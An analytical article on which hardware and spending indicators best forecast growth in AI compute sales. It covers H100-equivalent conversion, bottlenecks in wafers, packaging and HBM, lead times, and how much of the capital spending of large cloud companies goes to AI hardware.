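# Which hardware indicators best forecast the growth of AI compute

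## What AI compute is and what an indicator has to predict

AI compute is the total processing capacity of the chips that companies build to train and run AI models. Its growth limits how large the next models can be and how many people can use them, so companies, governments and researchers try to forecast it. Many forecasts start from the capital spending of large cloud companies, which is what they spend on long-lasting assets such as buildings, power equipment and servers. Other measures track the chips more directly. These include the share of that spending that buys AI hardware, shipments of particular chips, the balance of supply and demand for the specialised memory inside them, and how full the factories that make and assemble them are. Any of these measures could be a leading indicator, meaning one that changes before the quantity being forecast does. Comparing them requires choosing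 a single quantity to forecast, because people use "AI compute" to mean at least three different ones.

### Accelerators, their inputs and their buyers

An accelerator is a chip specialised for the huge volumes of parallel arithmetic that AI models require. Some accelerators are GPUs, general-purpose products that Nvidia and AMD sell to many buyers. Others are custom chips, which a large company designs mainly for its own data centres, often with outside help. For example, Google does the high-level design of its TPU, while the chip company Broadcom does the physical design and orders the manufacturing. Amazon's custom chip is Trainium.

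The five largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Most of these companies own no chip factories and send their designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the world's leading accelerators. Huawei relies on a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls restricted its access to TSMC.

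Each accelerator needs three main inputs, which Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* tracks quarterly. The processor die is the silicon that does the arithmetic, and TSMC makes it on its advanced nodes, which are its 3 to 5 nanometre production lines. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a set of stacked memory chips that sit beside the die and feed it data. It is the most expensive component, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of it. Packaging joins the die and memory on a single base, and most high-end accelerators use TSMC's packaging process, CoWoS.

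An accelerator needs silicon, memory and packaging, so a shortage of any one limits output even if the others are plentiful. Epoch AI judged that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025. Chip models differ in how much of each input they use, so you can't tell from a count of finished chips which input is scarce.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent from companies like these, so the financial accounts of a few cloud companies cover much of the demand.

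### The H100-equivalent

Unit counts mislead because accelerators differ so much in speed. Nvidia made about half of those 20 million chips but supplied more than 66% of the capacity. The usual remedy is the H100-equivalent, which expresses any accelerator's capacity as a number of Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines it by comparing peak rates of 8-bit arithmetic, a compact number format that AI companies now widely use both to train models and to run them. For a batch of N chips:

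$$\text{H100-equivalents} = N \times \frac{\text{peak 8-bit operations per second of one chip}}{\text{peak 8-bit operations per second of one H100}}$$

The H100's rate is 1,979 trillion operations a second. Relative to that rate, one of Google's TPU v7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s, Nvidia's newer B200 as about 2.5, and the H20, which Nvidia cut down for sale in China, as 0.15.

These specifications are theoretical, and two chips with the same peak rate can do quite different amounts of real work if one spends more time waiting for memory or for data from neighbouring chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that in the year to mid-2026, capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks step by step) grew 4.6 times, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. A forecast in H100-equivalents is therefore a forecast of arithmetic capacity, and may understate how fast capacity for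 a particular job is growing.

### Sold, installed and running compute

Compute sold in a quarter is the capacity of the accelerators that chip companies delivered in those three months. The installed total is the sum of all quarters to date. It can include chips that are not installed, because Epoch AI counts chips once they are ready for installation and does not subtract those that owners retire. Running compute is the part of the total that is switched on in data centres.

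A substantial share of the AI compute that has been sold is not yet running. Companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, about 16 million of those were running; if they take two, about 12 million were. Nobody knows the true delay. CoreWeave, which rents out AI hardware, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year it had cut this to weeks. But the full delay can be longer than installation, because Nvidia can book a sale before the cloud company receives the chip, such as when the chip goes to a server maker first. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes a delay of half a quarter to two quarters, with a median of about one quarter.

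The installed total has a different drawback, which is that it reacts slowly to changes in the pace of growth. Suppose quarterly sales have long grown by a factor of 2.5 a year and then abruptly slow to a factor of 1.5. At the break, the installed total equals about 1.1 years of sales at the current rate (1/ln 2.5). The following year adds about 1.2 years of sales at that same rate (0.5/ln 1.5), so the total still grows by a factor of about 2.1 that year and about 1.8 the year after. A milder version of this happened in 2025, when the installed total tripled but the compute added during the year was only 2.7 times the amount added in 2024.

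Growth rates for the two quantities are easy to mix up. Epoch AI estimated earlier that the installed total of compute from Nvidia chips alone had grown about 2.3 times a year since 2019. That rate looks close to Epoch's current figures for quarterly sales, which cover a shorter period.

Compute sold per quarter is the best target for an indicator because it changes direction before the other two quantities do. Running compute matters more to companies that train models, but a shortage of power or finished buildings could hold it down for a while even as chip sales boomed. Any forecast of the compute available to AI developers therefore has to include the delay between sale and operation.

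### The growth trend

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that quarterly additions of AI compute had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. They had grown roughly sixfold in 2023, after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush to buy Nvidia's new H100.

In January 2026 Epoch AI published a higher estimate of 3.3 times a year, a doubling every seven months, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Epoch AI fitted one exponential trend to every quarter since 2022, so the estimate combines the surge of 2023 with the slower years that followed. The quarterly totals below are sums from the 28 January edition of the chip-by-chip table behind that estimate.

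| Quarter | Compute sold (million H100-equivalents) | Change on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2022 | 0.09 | |
| Q1 2023 | 0.12 | +28% |
| Q2 2023 | 0.24 | +110% |
| Q3 2023 | 0.39 | +61% |
| Q4 2023 | 0.53 | +36% |
| Q1 2024 | 0.92 | +73% |
| Q2 2024 | 1.12 | +21% |
| Q3 2024 | 1.36 | +22% |
| Q4 2024 | 1.90 | +40% |
| Q1 2025 | 2.72 | +43% |
| Q2 2025 | 3.05 | +12% |
| Q3 2025 | 3.89 | +28% |

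Sales in the last quarter of 2023 were 5.9 times those of a year earlier. An exponential trend fitted only to the seven quarters from the start of 2024 in the January data gives slower growth, about 2.7 times a year. Later quarters and revisions probably explain the remaining drop to 2.5. The change from 3.3 to 2.5 therefore comes mostly from using a different window, and is not evidence that growth slowed between January and October 2026.

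The jump in the first quarter of 2024 also needs some care, because AMD, Amazon and Huawei enter the table only then, and their chips make up about 0.23 million of the 0.39 million increase. Epoch AI thought the missing earlier data had little effect on the trend because these makers had under 10% of production in early 2024, but the 28 January table gives them about 25% of the compute for that quarter.

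Epoch AI finds some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and the latest data may fall in a lull between generations of Nvidia chips. Nvidia had started shipping Rubin, its next generation of accelerators, but had not yet booked any Rubin sales in its fiscal quarter ending in July 2026. The table shows a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Growth of 2.5 times a year is about 26% a quarter, but actual quarterly growth since the start of 2024 has ranged from 12% to 43%. The two fastest quarters came as Nvidia's Blackwell generation replaced the H100, and the slowest came right after them.

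### What counts as an inflection

An inflection is a lasting change in the growth rate of quarterly additions. Because quarterly additions fluctuate, the change should last at least four quarters to count, since that period usually includes both the lull before a new generation of chips and the jump that follows it. By this definition, the shift from sixfold growth in 2023 to 2.5 times a year afterwards is clearly an inflection, but the 12% quarter in 2025 is not. It is too early to tell whether the possible slowing in 2026 is one.

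Sales can keep rising through an inflection. If growth dropped from 2.5 to 1.8 times a year, chip companies would still sell more compute each quarter than the one before, and every one of them might report record sales. After three years, though, quarterly sales would be about 2.7 times as large at the faster rate as at the slower one.

Under the four-quarter rule, nobody can confirm an inflection until about a year after it starts. Dating one precisely is also hard, because Nvidia's fiscal quarters do not match the calendar and Epoch AI spreads their sales evenly across calendar quarters, which smooths over sharp turns. Epoch AI's estimates for a given chip and quarter are mostly uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. If that error stays constant, it does not affect the growth rate, but if it changes from one generation of chips to the next, it can look like an inflection.

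### Five tests for an indicator

Lead time, coverage, directness, publication delay and revision are the properties that decide whether a measure is any use for spotting an inflection early.

Lead time is how long before quarterly sales a measure changes direction, and it is useful only to the extent that it exceeds the publication delay. A measure that turns two quarters ahead of sales but comes out a quarter late gives one quarter of warning. The target series is also published late. The trend estimate that Epoch AI published on 29 October 2026 used Nvidia results for a quarter that had ended in July. A measure with no lead can therefore still be useful if it comes out within a few weeks.

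Coverage is the share of the market that the measure takes in. An indicator that follows only Nvidia leaves out about a third of capacity, which would do no harm if that third grew at the same pace as the rest. It often doesn't. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, and a forecaster who watched only Nvidia's sales would have missed all of it. (A measure can also change its coverage partway through, as the table above does in 2024.)

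An indicator is more direct if converting it to H100-equivalents takes fewer assumptions. Converting dollars requires a price per chip and a guess at which chips the money bought. Converting wafers requires the number of good dies per wafer. Even converting a count of finished chips requires the mix of models, which matters a great deal. In that same quarter, the number of TPUs shipped rose by only about 65%, and the rest of the doubling came from the shift to more powerful versions.

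Revision is how much the numbers change after publication. Company accounts rarely change much, but estimates can. In January 2026 Epoch AI raised its estimate of the compute of Google's TPUs by 36%, according to its *Changelog*. The estimated number of chips rose only about 5%, but Epoch AI now assumed that Google had moved to each new generation faster. In March it cut its estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed its volumes. At roughly two-thirds of an H100 per chip, the cut was about 0.7 million H100-equivalents, more than the whole industry sold in the last quarter of 2023. Such revisions affect the target as well as the indicators, so an indicator that seems to have predicted a past turn should be checked against the figures forecasters had at the time.

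## From spending and components to computing power: lead times and bottlenecks

A forecaster can estimate the compute sold in a quarter by working out how much compute buyers' spending pays for, or how many accelerators can be made from the supply of wafers, packaging and memory. Capital spending, HBM supply and the other candidate indicators are each one term in one of these calculations, so each works as a forecast only if the other terms stay constant or change predictably.

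### From spending to compute

$$C = \frac{K \times s}{p} \times h$$

The compute added in a quarter, in H100-equivalents, is C = K × s × h / p. K is capital spending, s is the share of it spent on AI hardware, p is the price buyers pay per accelerator, and h is the accelerator's rating in H100-equivalents. Dividing AI hardware spending, K × s, by p gives the number of accelerators, and multiplying by h converts that number to H100-equivalents.

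Because the AI share includes servers and networking, p must cover an accelerator and its portion of that equipment. Epoch AI puts the price of the chip alone at about $25,000 for an H100, $37,000 for a B200 and $43,000 for a B300. Dividing a whole AI budget by those prices would overstate the compute it buys.

The computing power that a given budget buys also depends on the mix of chips. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 and a B300 are each equivalent to about 2.53 H100s. Spending $10 billion on chips alone buys 400,000 H100-equivalents as H100s, about 680,000 as B200s, or about 590,000 as B300s. The B300 is newer than the B200 but provides 14% less 8-bit arithmetic per dollar.

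Growth factors multiply:

$$G_C = G_K \times G_s \times G_{h/p}$$

Here each G is the factor by which a quantity grows in a year, and h/p is compute per dollar. In an invented example, capital spending grows by a factor of 1.7, the AI share of it rises from 40% to 50%, and a dollar buys 1.2 times as much compute. The compute added that year is then about 2.55 times the amount added the year before. If the share stays at 50% the next year and the other factors repeat, the growth factor drops to about 2.0. That would be an inflection if it lasted, but it wouldn't show in total capital spending, which would still be growing by a factor of 1.7. Because the share can't pass 100%, its contribution to growth has to fade at some point.

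### From components to accelerators

$$N = y_p \times \min\left(W \, d \, y_d,\;\; P \, k,\;\; \frac{M}{m}\right)$$

N is the number of accelerators that factories can make, and "min" means the smallest of the three quantities in the brackets:

- W is the number of advanced-node wafers that AI chip designers can get, d is the number of accelerators whose dies fit on one wafer, and y_d is the fraction of dies that pass testing.
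- P is the number of packaging wafers, and k is the number of accelerators that fit on each.
- M is the supply of HBM in gigabytes, and m is the number of gigabytes on each accelerator.
- y_p is the fraction of accelerators that survive packaging.

This formula rearranges those in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-components data, which calculate the components needed for a given number of chips. Packaging yield is outside the brackets because a packaging failure wastes both the die and the memory. Epoch AI uses 95% to 99% for the mature version of CoWoS and somewhat less for the newer version in Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Die yield affects only the wafer term, but it varies more, typically from 50% to 85%. Raising it from 50% to 85% would give 70% more good dies from the same wafers.

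Suppose that one quarter's wafers are enough for 1.5 million accelerators, packaging for 1.2 million and HBM for 1.0 million. If no units are lost in packaging, factories can make 1.0 million. Adding 20% more packaging doesn't change that. Adding 20% more HBM raises output by 200,000, but so does adding 50% more, because there is only enough packaging for 1.2 million. A forecast based on HBM alone would therefore be right until output reaches 1.2 million and too high after that. A forecaster who tracked only wafers would learn only that output can't exceed 1.5 million.

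This argument applies to capacity, the amount of an input that factories could supply, rather than the amount used. Every accelerator needs a die, a package and memory, so the use of all three rises with output, whichever one is scarce. A weekly count of accelerators entering TSMC's packaging lines would predict sales well even if half the lines were idle. TSMC publishes no such count, and most outside estimates of packaging describe capacity.

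AI chip designers can also get more of an input by outbidding other buyers, if other buyers remain. In 2025 the four largest US designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took roughly a tenth of advanced-node wafers but around nine-tenths of packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Taking everyone else's supply would have increased their wafer supply about tenfold, but their packaging and HBM supply by only about 11%. This is why Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes wafers as a "softer constraint" in 2024 and 2025, even though the factories that made them were busy.

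### When the bottleneck moves

Packaging limited production in late 2024 and early 2025, according to the same Epoch AI account. TSMC then expanded its packaging lines quickly, and HBM became the limit later in 2025. Epoch AI infers this mainly from the share of each input that AI chip designers took. The inference is reasonable but indirect, since both the amount taken and the total supply are estimates. If it's right, a forecaster who used packaging capacity to estimate output in early 2025 would have been tracking the wrong input by the end of the year.

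Sources in 2026 named different bottlenecks. In April, a JPMorgan analyst said on the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that TSMC's customers were describing wafers as the biggest constraint. In May, Epoch AI reported that people expected the memory shortage to continue through 2027. In July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that packaging was so tight that it was limiting customers' growth. By September, Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reported that 3-nanometre wafers, 2-nanometre wafers and CoWoS packaging were all in short supply.

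These accounts may all be roughly right. TSMC sells wafers and packaging but not HBM, so it sees only part of the shortage. Chip designers have little reason to buy packaging that they can't fill with memory, so orders for wafers, packaging and HBM tend to stay in proportion, while suppliers add capacity where the queue is longest. Both tendencies push the three limits closer together. When they are close, a jump in one input's supply adds little output, and the best guide to output is probably the input that is growing slowest after allowing for how much of it each chip uses.

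All of this assumes that buyers want more accelerators than factories can make. If they don't, spending determines sales and some factory capacity is idle. The switch is hard to see in supply data because factories keep working through unfilled orders after demand falls. Suppose buyers are waiting for nine months' worth of output and new orders drop to half the rate of output. Factories could then run full for another 18 months, unless buyers cancelled. Component use would not show the drop during that time, but new orders would show it immediately.

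### How early each stage comes

The table shows the timing. The component rows come from Epoch AI, the factory row comes from Wei's April remarks on the TSMC call, and the last row uses Epoch AI's assumption about the delay between sale and operation.

| Stage | Typical time before the sale | Range |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC starts building a new factory | 3 to 5 years | 2 to 3 years to build, then 1 to 2 to reach full output |
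| Processor die finished | 10 weeks | 8 to 14 weeks |
| HBM committed to the package | 8 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |
| Chip enters packaging | 8 weeks | 6 to 10 weeks |
| Chip starts running | about one quarter *after* the sale | half a quarter to two quarters after |

Chips sold in the first ten weeks of a 13-week quarter contain dies from the previous quarter. If chip companies sell evenly through the quarter, about 77% (10/13) of die use therefore falls one quarter before the sale. For packaging and HBM, Epoch AI assigns two-thirds of use to the previous quarter and one-third to the quarter of sale. Component use therefore leads sales by a bit less than one quarter and running compute by a bit less than two quarters.

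The lag for dies is the least certain of these. Epoch AI's *FAQ* for the same dataset gives 12 weeks, while a separate Epoch AI estimate of annual shares uses 16. At 16 weeks, nearly a quarter of the dies would date from two quarters before the sale.

Epoch AI's component series can't provide this warning, because Epoch AI calculates most component use from chip sales and then shifts it back in time. Its figures for the last quarter of 2025 also came out in May 2026, months after most of the chips in question went on sale. Forecasters who want advance warning need data that suppliers publish independently, such as TSMC's revenue by manufacturing node. TSMC reported this revenue for the quarter to June on 16 July 2026, about eleven weeks before the end of the quarter in which most chips made from that revenue's wafers would sell. However, accelerators use only a small part of those wafers.

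Capacity plans extend much further ahead. In April TSMC scheduled new 3-nanometre production for the first half of 2027 in Tainan, the second half of 2027 in Arizona and 2028 in Japan. In October it announced another Tainan factory for the first half of 2028 and moved Arizona up to the third quarter of 2027, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese financial news site's account of that month's earnings call. So new factories can't relieve a 3-nanometre shortage before 2027.

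Until then, extra wafers have to come from existing buildings. TSMC is converting 5-nanometre tools to make 3-nanometre wafers, which moves capacity from the production family that makes Blackwell to the one that will make Rubin. A forecaster following only one of these families would misread the change. Packaging lines take less time to build than wafer factories, and TSMC's packaging capacity roughly doubled during 2025.

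These plans give years of notice about the limit on output, but they are much less useful for predicting when growth will speed up or slow down. In July TSMC raised its 2026 capital budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion and kept it there in October, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Some of that money buys tools for existing buildings, which can raise output fairly soon, and some starts factories that won't reach full output until around 2030. Wei declined to give a schedule for a further $100 billion of investment in Arizona because the timing would depend on the market.

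A capacity plan is also a demand forecast. Wei said that TSMC collects demand figures from its customers and from the cloud companies that buy from them, and applies its own judgement because "all the truth together is not a truth". If TSMC misjudges demand, a forecaster who relies on its plans makes the same mistake.

Data centre buildings and grid connections often take more than a year, so companies commit to them well before the chips arrive. Wei said that TSMC checks the progress of AI data centres, including their buildings and racks, to make sure its chips don't end up in inventory. A shortage of finished data centres could therefore reduce chip production.

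### Memory per unit of compute, from the H100 to the B300

The H100 carries 80 gigabytes of HBM and the B300 carries 288, which is 3.6 times as much. The B300's rating is only 2.53 times the H100's. Dividing memory by rating (m/h) gives the memory that each unit of compute requires:

| Chip | HBM (GB) | H100-equivalents | GB per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 | 1.00 | 80 |
| H200 | 141 | 1.00 | 141 |
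| B200 | 192 | 2.53 | 76 |
| B300 | 288 | 2.53 | 114 |

The B300 needs 42% more memory than the H100 for the same amount of 8-bit arithmetic. When HBM limits chip production, and ignoring packaging losses, total compute is the HBM supply divided by the memory per chip, times the compute per chip. Suppose an industry that made only H100s switched entirely to B300s while HBM output tripled. It would make 0.83 times as many chips, because each B300 uses 3.6 times as much memory, and those chips would provide 2.1 times the compute. Someone who assumed that compute grows in line with HBM would have forecast a tripling.

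The ratio doesn't move steadily in one direction, though. The H200 has the same rating as the H100 but more memory, so a switch from H200s to B200s would let compute grow 86% with no extra HBM. The next switch, from B200s to B300s, would use 50% more HBM and add no compute. HBM output can therefore grow faster or slower than compute for a year or so, depending on which chips are replacing which.

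What the B300's extra memory costs depends on the bottleneck. Nvidia added it with taller stacks rather than more of them, so a B300 takes up about as much room on a packaging wafer as a B200. If packaging is the binding input, switching to the B300 costs no compute. If HBM is, the same supply makes a third fewer chips. (The extra memory still helps with agentic inference, a benefit that H100-equivalents leave out.)

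### Where the formulas fail

The supply formula gives the number of chips that factories can make, but sales differ from production by the change in inventories. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, probably for sale in China once exports were allowed. That is 0.7 million H100-equivalents, or 18% of the compute sold in the third quarter of 2025. Those chips had already used wafers, packaging and HBM. US export restrictions in April 2025 also stranded 600,000 to 700,000 of Nvidia's H20 chips.

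Weak demand, like a trade restriction, can leave finished chips unsold. AMD's inventory of finished products roughly doubled in 2025, to $2.2 billion, and Epoch AI suspects that this includes unsold accelerators, since one of AMD's models sold less well than expected. Memory purchases can also run ahead of use. Epoch AI assumes that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) makes up about half of the raw materials Nvidia holds for its GPUs.

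The formula also treats the way an accelerator is made as fixed, which is reasonable over a few months but not a few years. Designers can put less memory on a chip or send the packaging to another company. Focus Taiwan reports that TSMC uses outside packaging firms to raise output. In July, Wei welcomed EMIB-T, a rival packaging technology from Intel, because it would let TSMC sell more wafers. A series that covers only TSMC's own CoWoS lines would miss accelerators that other companies package, and might show a slowdown that hadn't happened.

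The three inputs are not fully independent. TSMC's 3-nanometre lines also make the base dies that sit under some HBM stacks, so a shortage of wafers can cause a shortage of memory. Demand for AI agents is also raising demand for ordinary processors (CPUs), which compete with accelerators for the same wafers. TSMC says it works with customers to balance the two. AI spending could therefore grow without any increase in the number of wafers available for accelerators.

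Prices cause the most trouble for the demand formula, because p rises when supply is short. If accelerators cost 20% more, 20% more spending buys the same compute. How much a shortage raises prices probably depends on which supplier is short. Wei said that TSMC would not suddenly raise its prices four- or fivefold, and joked about being jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin, compared with 67.7% at TSMC that quarter. A wafer shortage is therefore likely to lead mostly to longer waits, while an HBM shortage is likely to lead mostly to higher prices.

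The same problem affects HBM data, because Epoch AI measures the HBM market in dollars and converts chips to dollars using an assumed price for each generation of memory. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% to 63% of the cost of AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025. The B300's larger memory accounts for some of that increase, but higher HBM prices would also raise the share, even if memory capacity stayed the same.

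## Company accounts: how much capital spending buys AI hardware

Any other indicator is worth having only if it forecasts compute better than the total capital spending of the largest cloud companies. The table compares that total with the growth in compute sold. The spending for 2022 to 2025 comes from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* (a hyperscaler is a very large cloud company). The 2026 figure is the sum of the guidance that Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft gave with their October results, as tallied by Fitzgerald (2026) in *Follow the CAPEX*. The compute column uses Epoch AI's data on chip sales.

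| Year | Capital spending | Growth | Compute sold, against the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $159 billion | | |
| 2023 | $154 billion | −3% | 5.9× (fourth quarters only) |
| 2024 | $241 billion | +56% | about 4× |
| 2025 | $416 billion | +73% | 2.7× |
| 2026 | $720–740 billion | +73% to +78% | year not complete |

The 4× for 2024 is somewhat too high, because three chip makers entered the data that year. Capital spending dipped in 2023 while compute sales rose sharply, as companies shifted money towards accelerators. Epoch AI fitted a trend to the spending of five companies (the four above and Oracle) from spring 2023 to the end of 2025 and found growth of 72% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 66% to 78%. Dividing the 2.5-fold annual growth in compute sales by 1.72 gives about 1.45, so compute sold per dollar of these companies' capital spending has risen by roughly 45%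 a year. A rising AI share of spending, better chips and faster growth among other buyers could each explain part of this increase. Forecasting compute from total spending therefore requires guessing how long the 45% growth will last.

The total also depends on what is counted. Bloomberg put the four companies' 2025 capital spending at $359 billion, according to Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026). Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, on the Platformonomics blog, puts it at $416 billion. Fitzgerald includes equipment acquired through finance leases, and Microsoft's leases alone came to $29 billion, about half of the gap. Epoch AI found that the companies' own definitions differ too. Microsoft counts new finance leases and equipment it has received but not paid for, Meta counts repayments on its leases, and Alphabet and Oracle count only cash purchases.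 Comparing Bloomberg's 2025 total with Fitzgerald's 2026 total would give growth of about 103%, while the like-for-like figure is about 75%.

Over a single quarter, these differences can hide a change in the spending trend or make one appear. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier and 22% more than in the second quarter. Fitzgerald puts the total for the first nine months at about $515 billion. If the companies meet their guidance, that leaves $205–225 billion for the fourth quarter, roughly the same as in the third. The Financial Times, as reported in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, counts $207 billion for the third quarter and $232 billion for the fourth, a rise of 12%.

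Full-year guidance has also been inaccurate. In January, the four companies' plans for 2026 totaled a little over $640 billion. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* extended its trend to 2026 and projected $770 billion for five companies, but noted that company statements and analysts pointed to slower growth. Oracle now expects to spend $90–95 billion in its fiscal year to May 2027, according to IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*. That puts the five on course for more than $800 billion, so the simple trend was closer than the guidance, though still too low.

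In Vanguard's chart, spending reaches about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and stays at $1.1–1.2 trillion a year to 2030. That would be a very sharp slowdown in growth. But analysts' forecasts for 2026 were too low, and Amazon and Alphabet have told investors to expect much higher spending in 2027, so the flat line after 2027 probably reflects how little analysts know about those years.

### What the companies disclose

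None of these companies reports how much of its capital spending goes to AI. Microsoft and Alphabet come closest, because they separate equipment that wears out in a few years from buildings that last for decades.

Short-lived assets, as Microsoft calls them, are mostly GPUs and CPUs. They made up roughly half of its capital spending in the quarter to September 2025, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025), a firm that analyses the company. Microsoft put the share at roughly two-thirds for the first quarter of 2026 on its April results call (Microsoft, 2026) and gave the same share for the second quarter on its July call (Microsoft, 2026).

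| Quarter | Capital spending | Short-lived share | Short-lived spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $34.9 billion | about 1/2 | about $17 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $31.9 billion | about 2/3 | about $21 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $41.0 billion | about 2/3 | about $27 billion |

Between the first two rows, total spending fell by 9% and short-lived spending rose by about 22%. The fractions are rounded, but short-lived spending rose even if "half" meant 53% and "two-thirds" meant 63%. Microsoft attributed the dip in total spending in the first quarter of 2026 to the timing of construction and of finance leases, which it records in full in the quarter they start. A forecaster who followed the total would have seen a slowdown that had little to do with hardware.

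The second increase in the table overstates the growth in hardware purchases. Short-lived spending rose by about $6 billion between the first and second quarters of 2026, but Microsoft had warned in April that higher component prices would account for roughly $5 billion of the coming increase in total spending. If nearly all of that $5 billion fell on servers, Microsoft bought only slightly more hardware than in the quarter before.

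Short-lived assets also include a lot of equipment that isn't AI hardware, such as ordinary servers and storage. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, listed replacing old servers among the uses competing for new equipment. In April she described short-lived spending as primarily "GPUs and CPUs". In July she said "CPUs and GPUs", explaining that customers were building products that needed both. The change of order may mean nothing, but her explanation suggests that Microsoft is spending a larger share on CPUs. Two-thirds is therefore an upper limit on Microsoft's AI hardware share, and the real figure could be well below it.

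Alphabet reported that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking equipment, and 35% on data centres. Its capital spending totalled $51.4 billion, the vast majority of it on technical infrastructure, so servers and networking cost at most about $33 billion. The same servers run Search, YouTube and the cloud business, and Fitzgerald considers Alphabet the least transparent of the four about its spending.

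Alphabet's capital spending also leaves out some accelerators. The company now sells TPU systems to outside customers, and it counts the hardware for those sales as inventory rather than capital spending. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's capital spending rose only 14% while Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled. Some of that gap is probably timing, since the chips Broadcom ships still have to go into servers, but sales to outside customers would also produce a gap.

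Amazon reports capital spending for its cloud business, AWS, separately. AWS accounted for $96.5 billion of the company's $134.7 billion in 2025, or 72%, and $51.1 billion of $78.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 65%. (Fitzgerald's text gives 73% for that quarter, which doesn't match the dollar figures.) The rest goes to things such as warehouses, vans and satellites. Fitzgerald calls counting all of Amazon's capital spending as data-centre spending the most common mistake in this area, an error of nearly $40 billion in 2025. The AWS figure also combines buildings, ordinary servers and accelerators, so the AI share can't be calculated from it alone.

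Meta has no public cloud business to separate out, and its capital spending guidance covers the whole company. The most useful part of the guidance is often Meta's reason for changing it. Earlier in 2026, Meta attributed a higher forecast to an expected rise in component prices, a problem that also appears in Microsoft's accounts.

### Estimating the AI share from outside

Epoch AI estimates that a typical large AI data centre costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion, or 68%, is computing hardware. A company that built only AI data centres at a steady pace would therefore spend roughly two-thirds of its capital spending on hardware. Microsoft and Alphabet both spend about that share, but this is weak evidence that nearly all their new building is for AI, because ordinary data centres may have a similar split.

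The condition about a steady pace matters for forecasting because companies put up buildings before they fill them. When a company speeds up construction, the hardware share of its spending falls first and recovers later, so a falling share could mean that more compute is on its way. The rise in Microsoft's share from one-half to two-thirds might have come from filling data centres that it started a year or two earlier.

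The share can also be estimated from chip sales. Chip companies sold about 3.9 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2025. At $37,000 for a B200, one H100-equivalent costs about $14,600, so those chips would have cost about $57 billion. If the five largest cloud companies bought 71% of them, in line with Epoch AI's estimate of their share of installed compute, they paid about $40 billion. The four largest spent $113 billion on capital projects that quarter, by the Financial Times' count. Chips would then be about 36% of capital spending, or somewhat less with Oracle's spending included. Counting servers and networking would raise the AI share, while accounting for Google's TPUs, which cost Google less than Nvidia's prices, would lower it. A third to a half seems a fair guess for AI hardware's share of capital spending in late 2025.

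That estimate partly depends on the company accounts. Epoch AI works out which cloud company owns which Nvidia chips by starting from Nvidia's disclosure that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. It divides that revenue among them using analysts' estimates, then adjusts the result in light of capital spending, which led it to raise Meta's share. Some of any agreement between the ownership and spending figures therefore comes from the method.

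Epoch AI measures AI investment in the US economy as a whole partly by counting spending on computers above its earlier trend. A crude version for the cloud companies assumes that ordinary capital spending stayed at its 2022 level of $159 billion and counts everything above that as AI. AI spending would then be $82 billion in 2024, $257 billion in 2025 and about $571 billion in 2026, or 34%, 62% and 78% of the total. Its growth would slow markedly, from 3.1-fold in 2025 to 2.2-fold in 2026, while growth in total capital spending would not slow. With a baseline of $100 billion, AI spending would grow 2.2-fold and then 2.0-fold, and most of the slowdown disappears. The method is too sensitive to the assumed baseline to show when growth in AI spending changes.

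### Microsoft's guidance for 2026

In April 2026 Microsoft told investors that it would spend roughly $190 billion in the calendar year, 61% more than the $118 billion it spent in 2025 by Fitzgerald's count. Higher component prices accounted for about $25 billion of the planned spending, which was more than a third of the increase. Without them, spending would grow by 40% to $165 billion. If two-thirds of the $190 billion was for short-lived assets and the whole price effect fell on them, Microsoft expected higher prices to raise the cost of its hardware by about a quarter.

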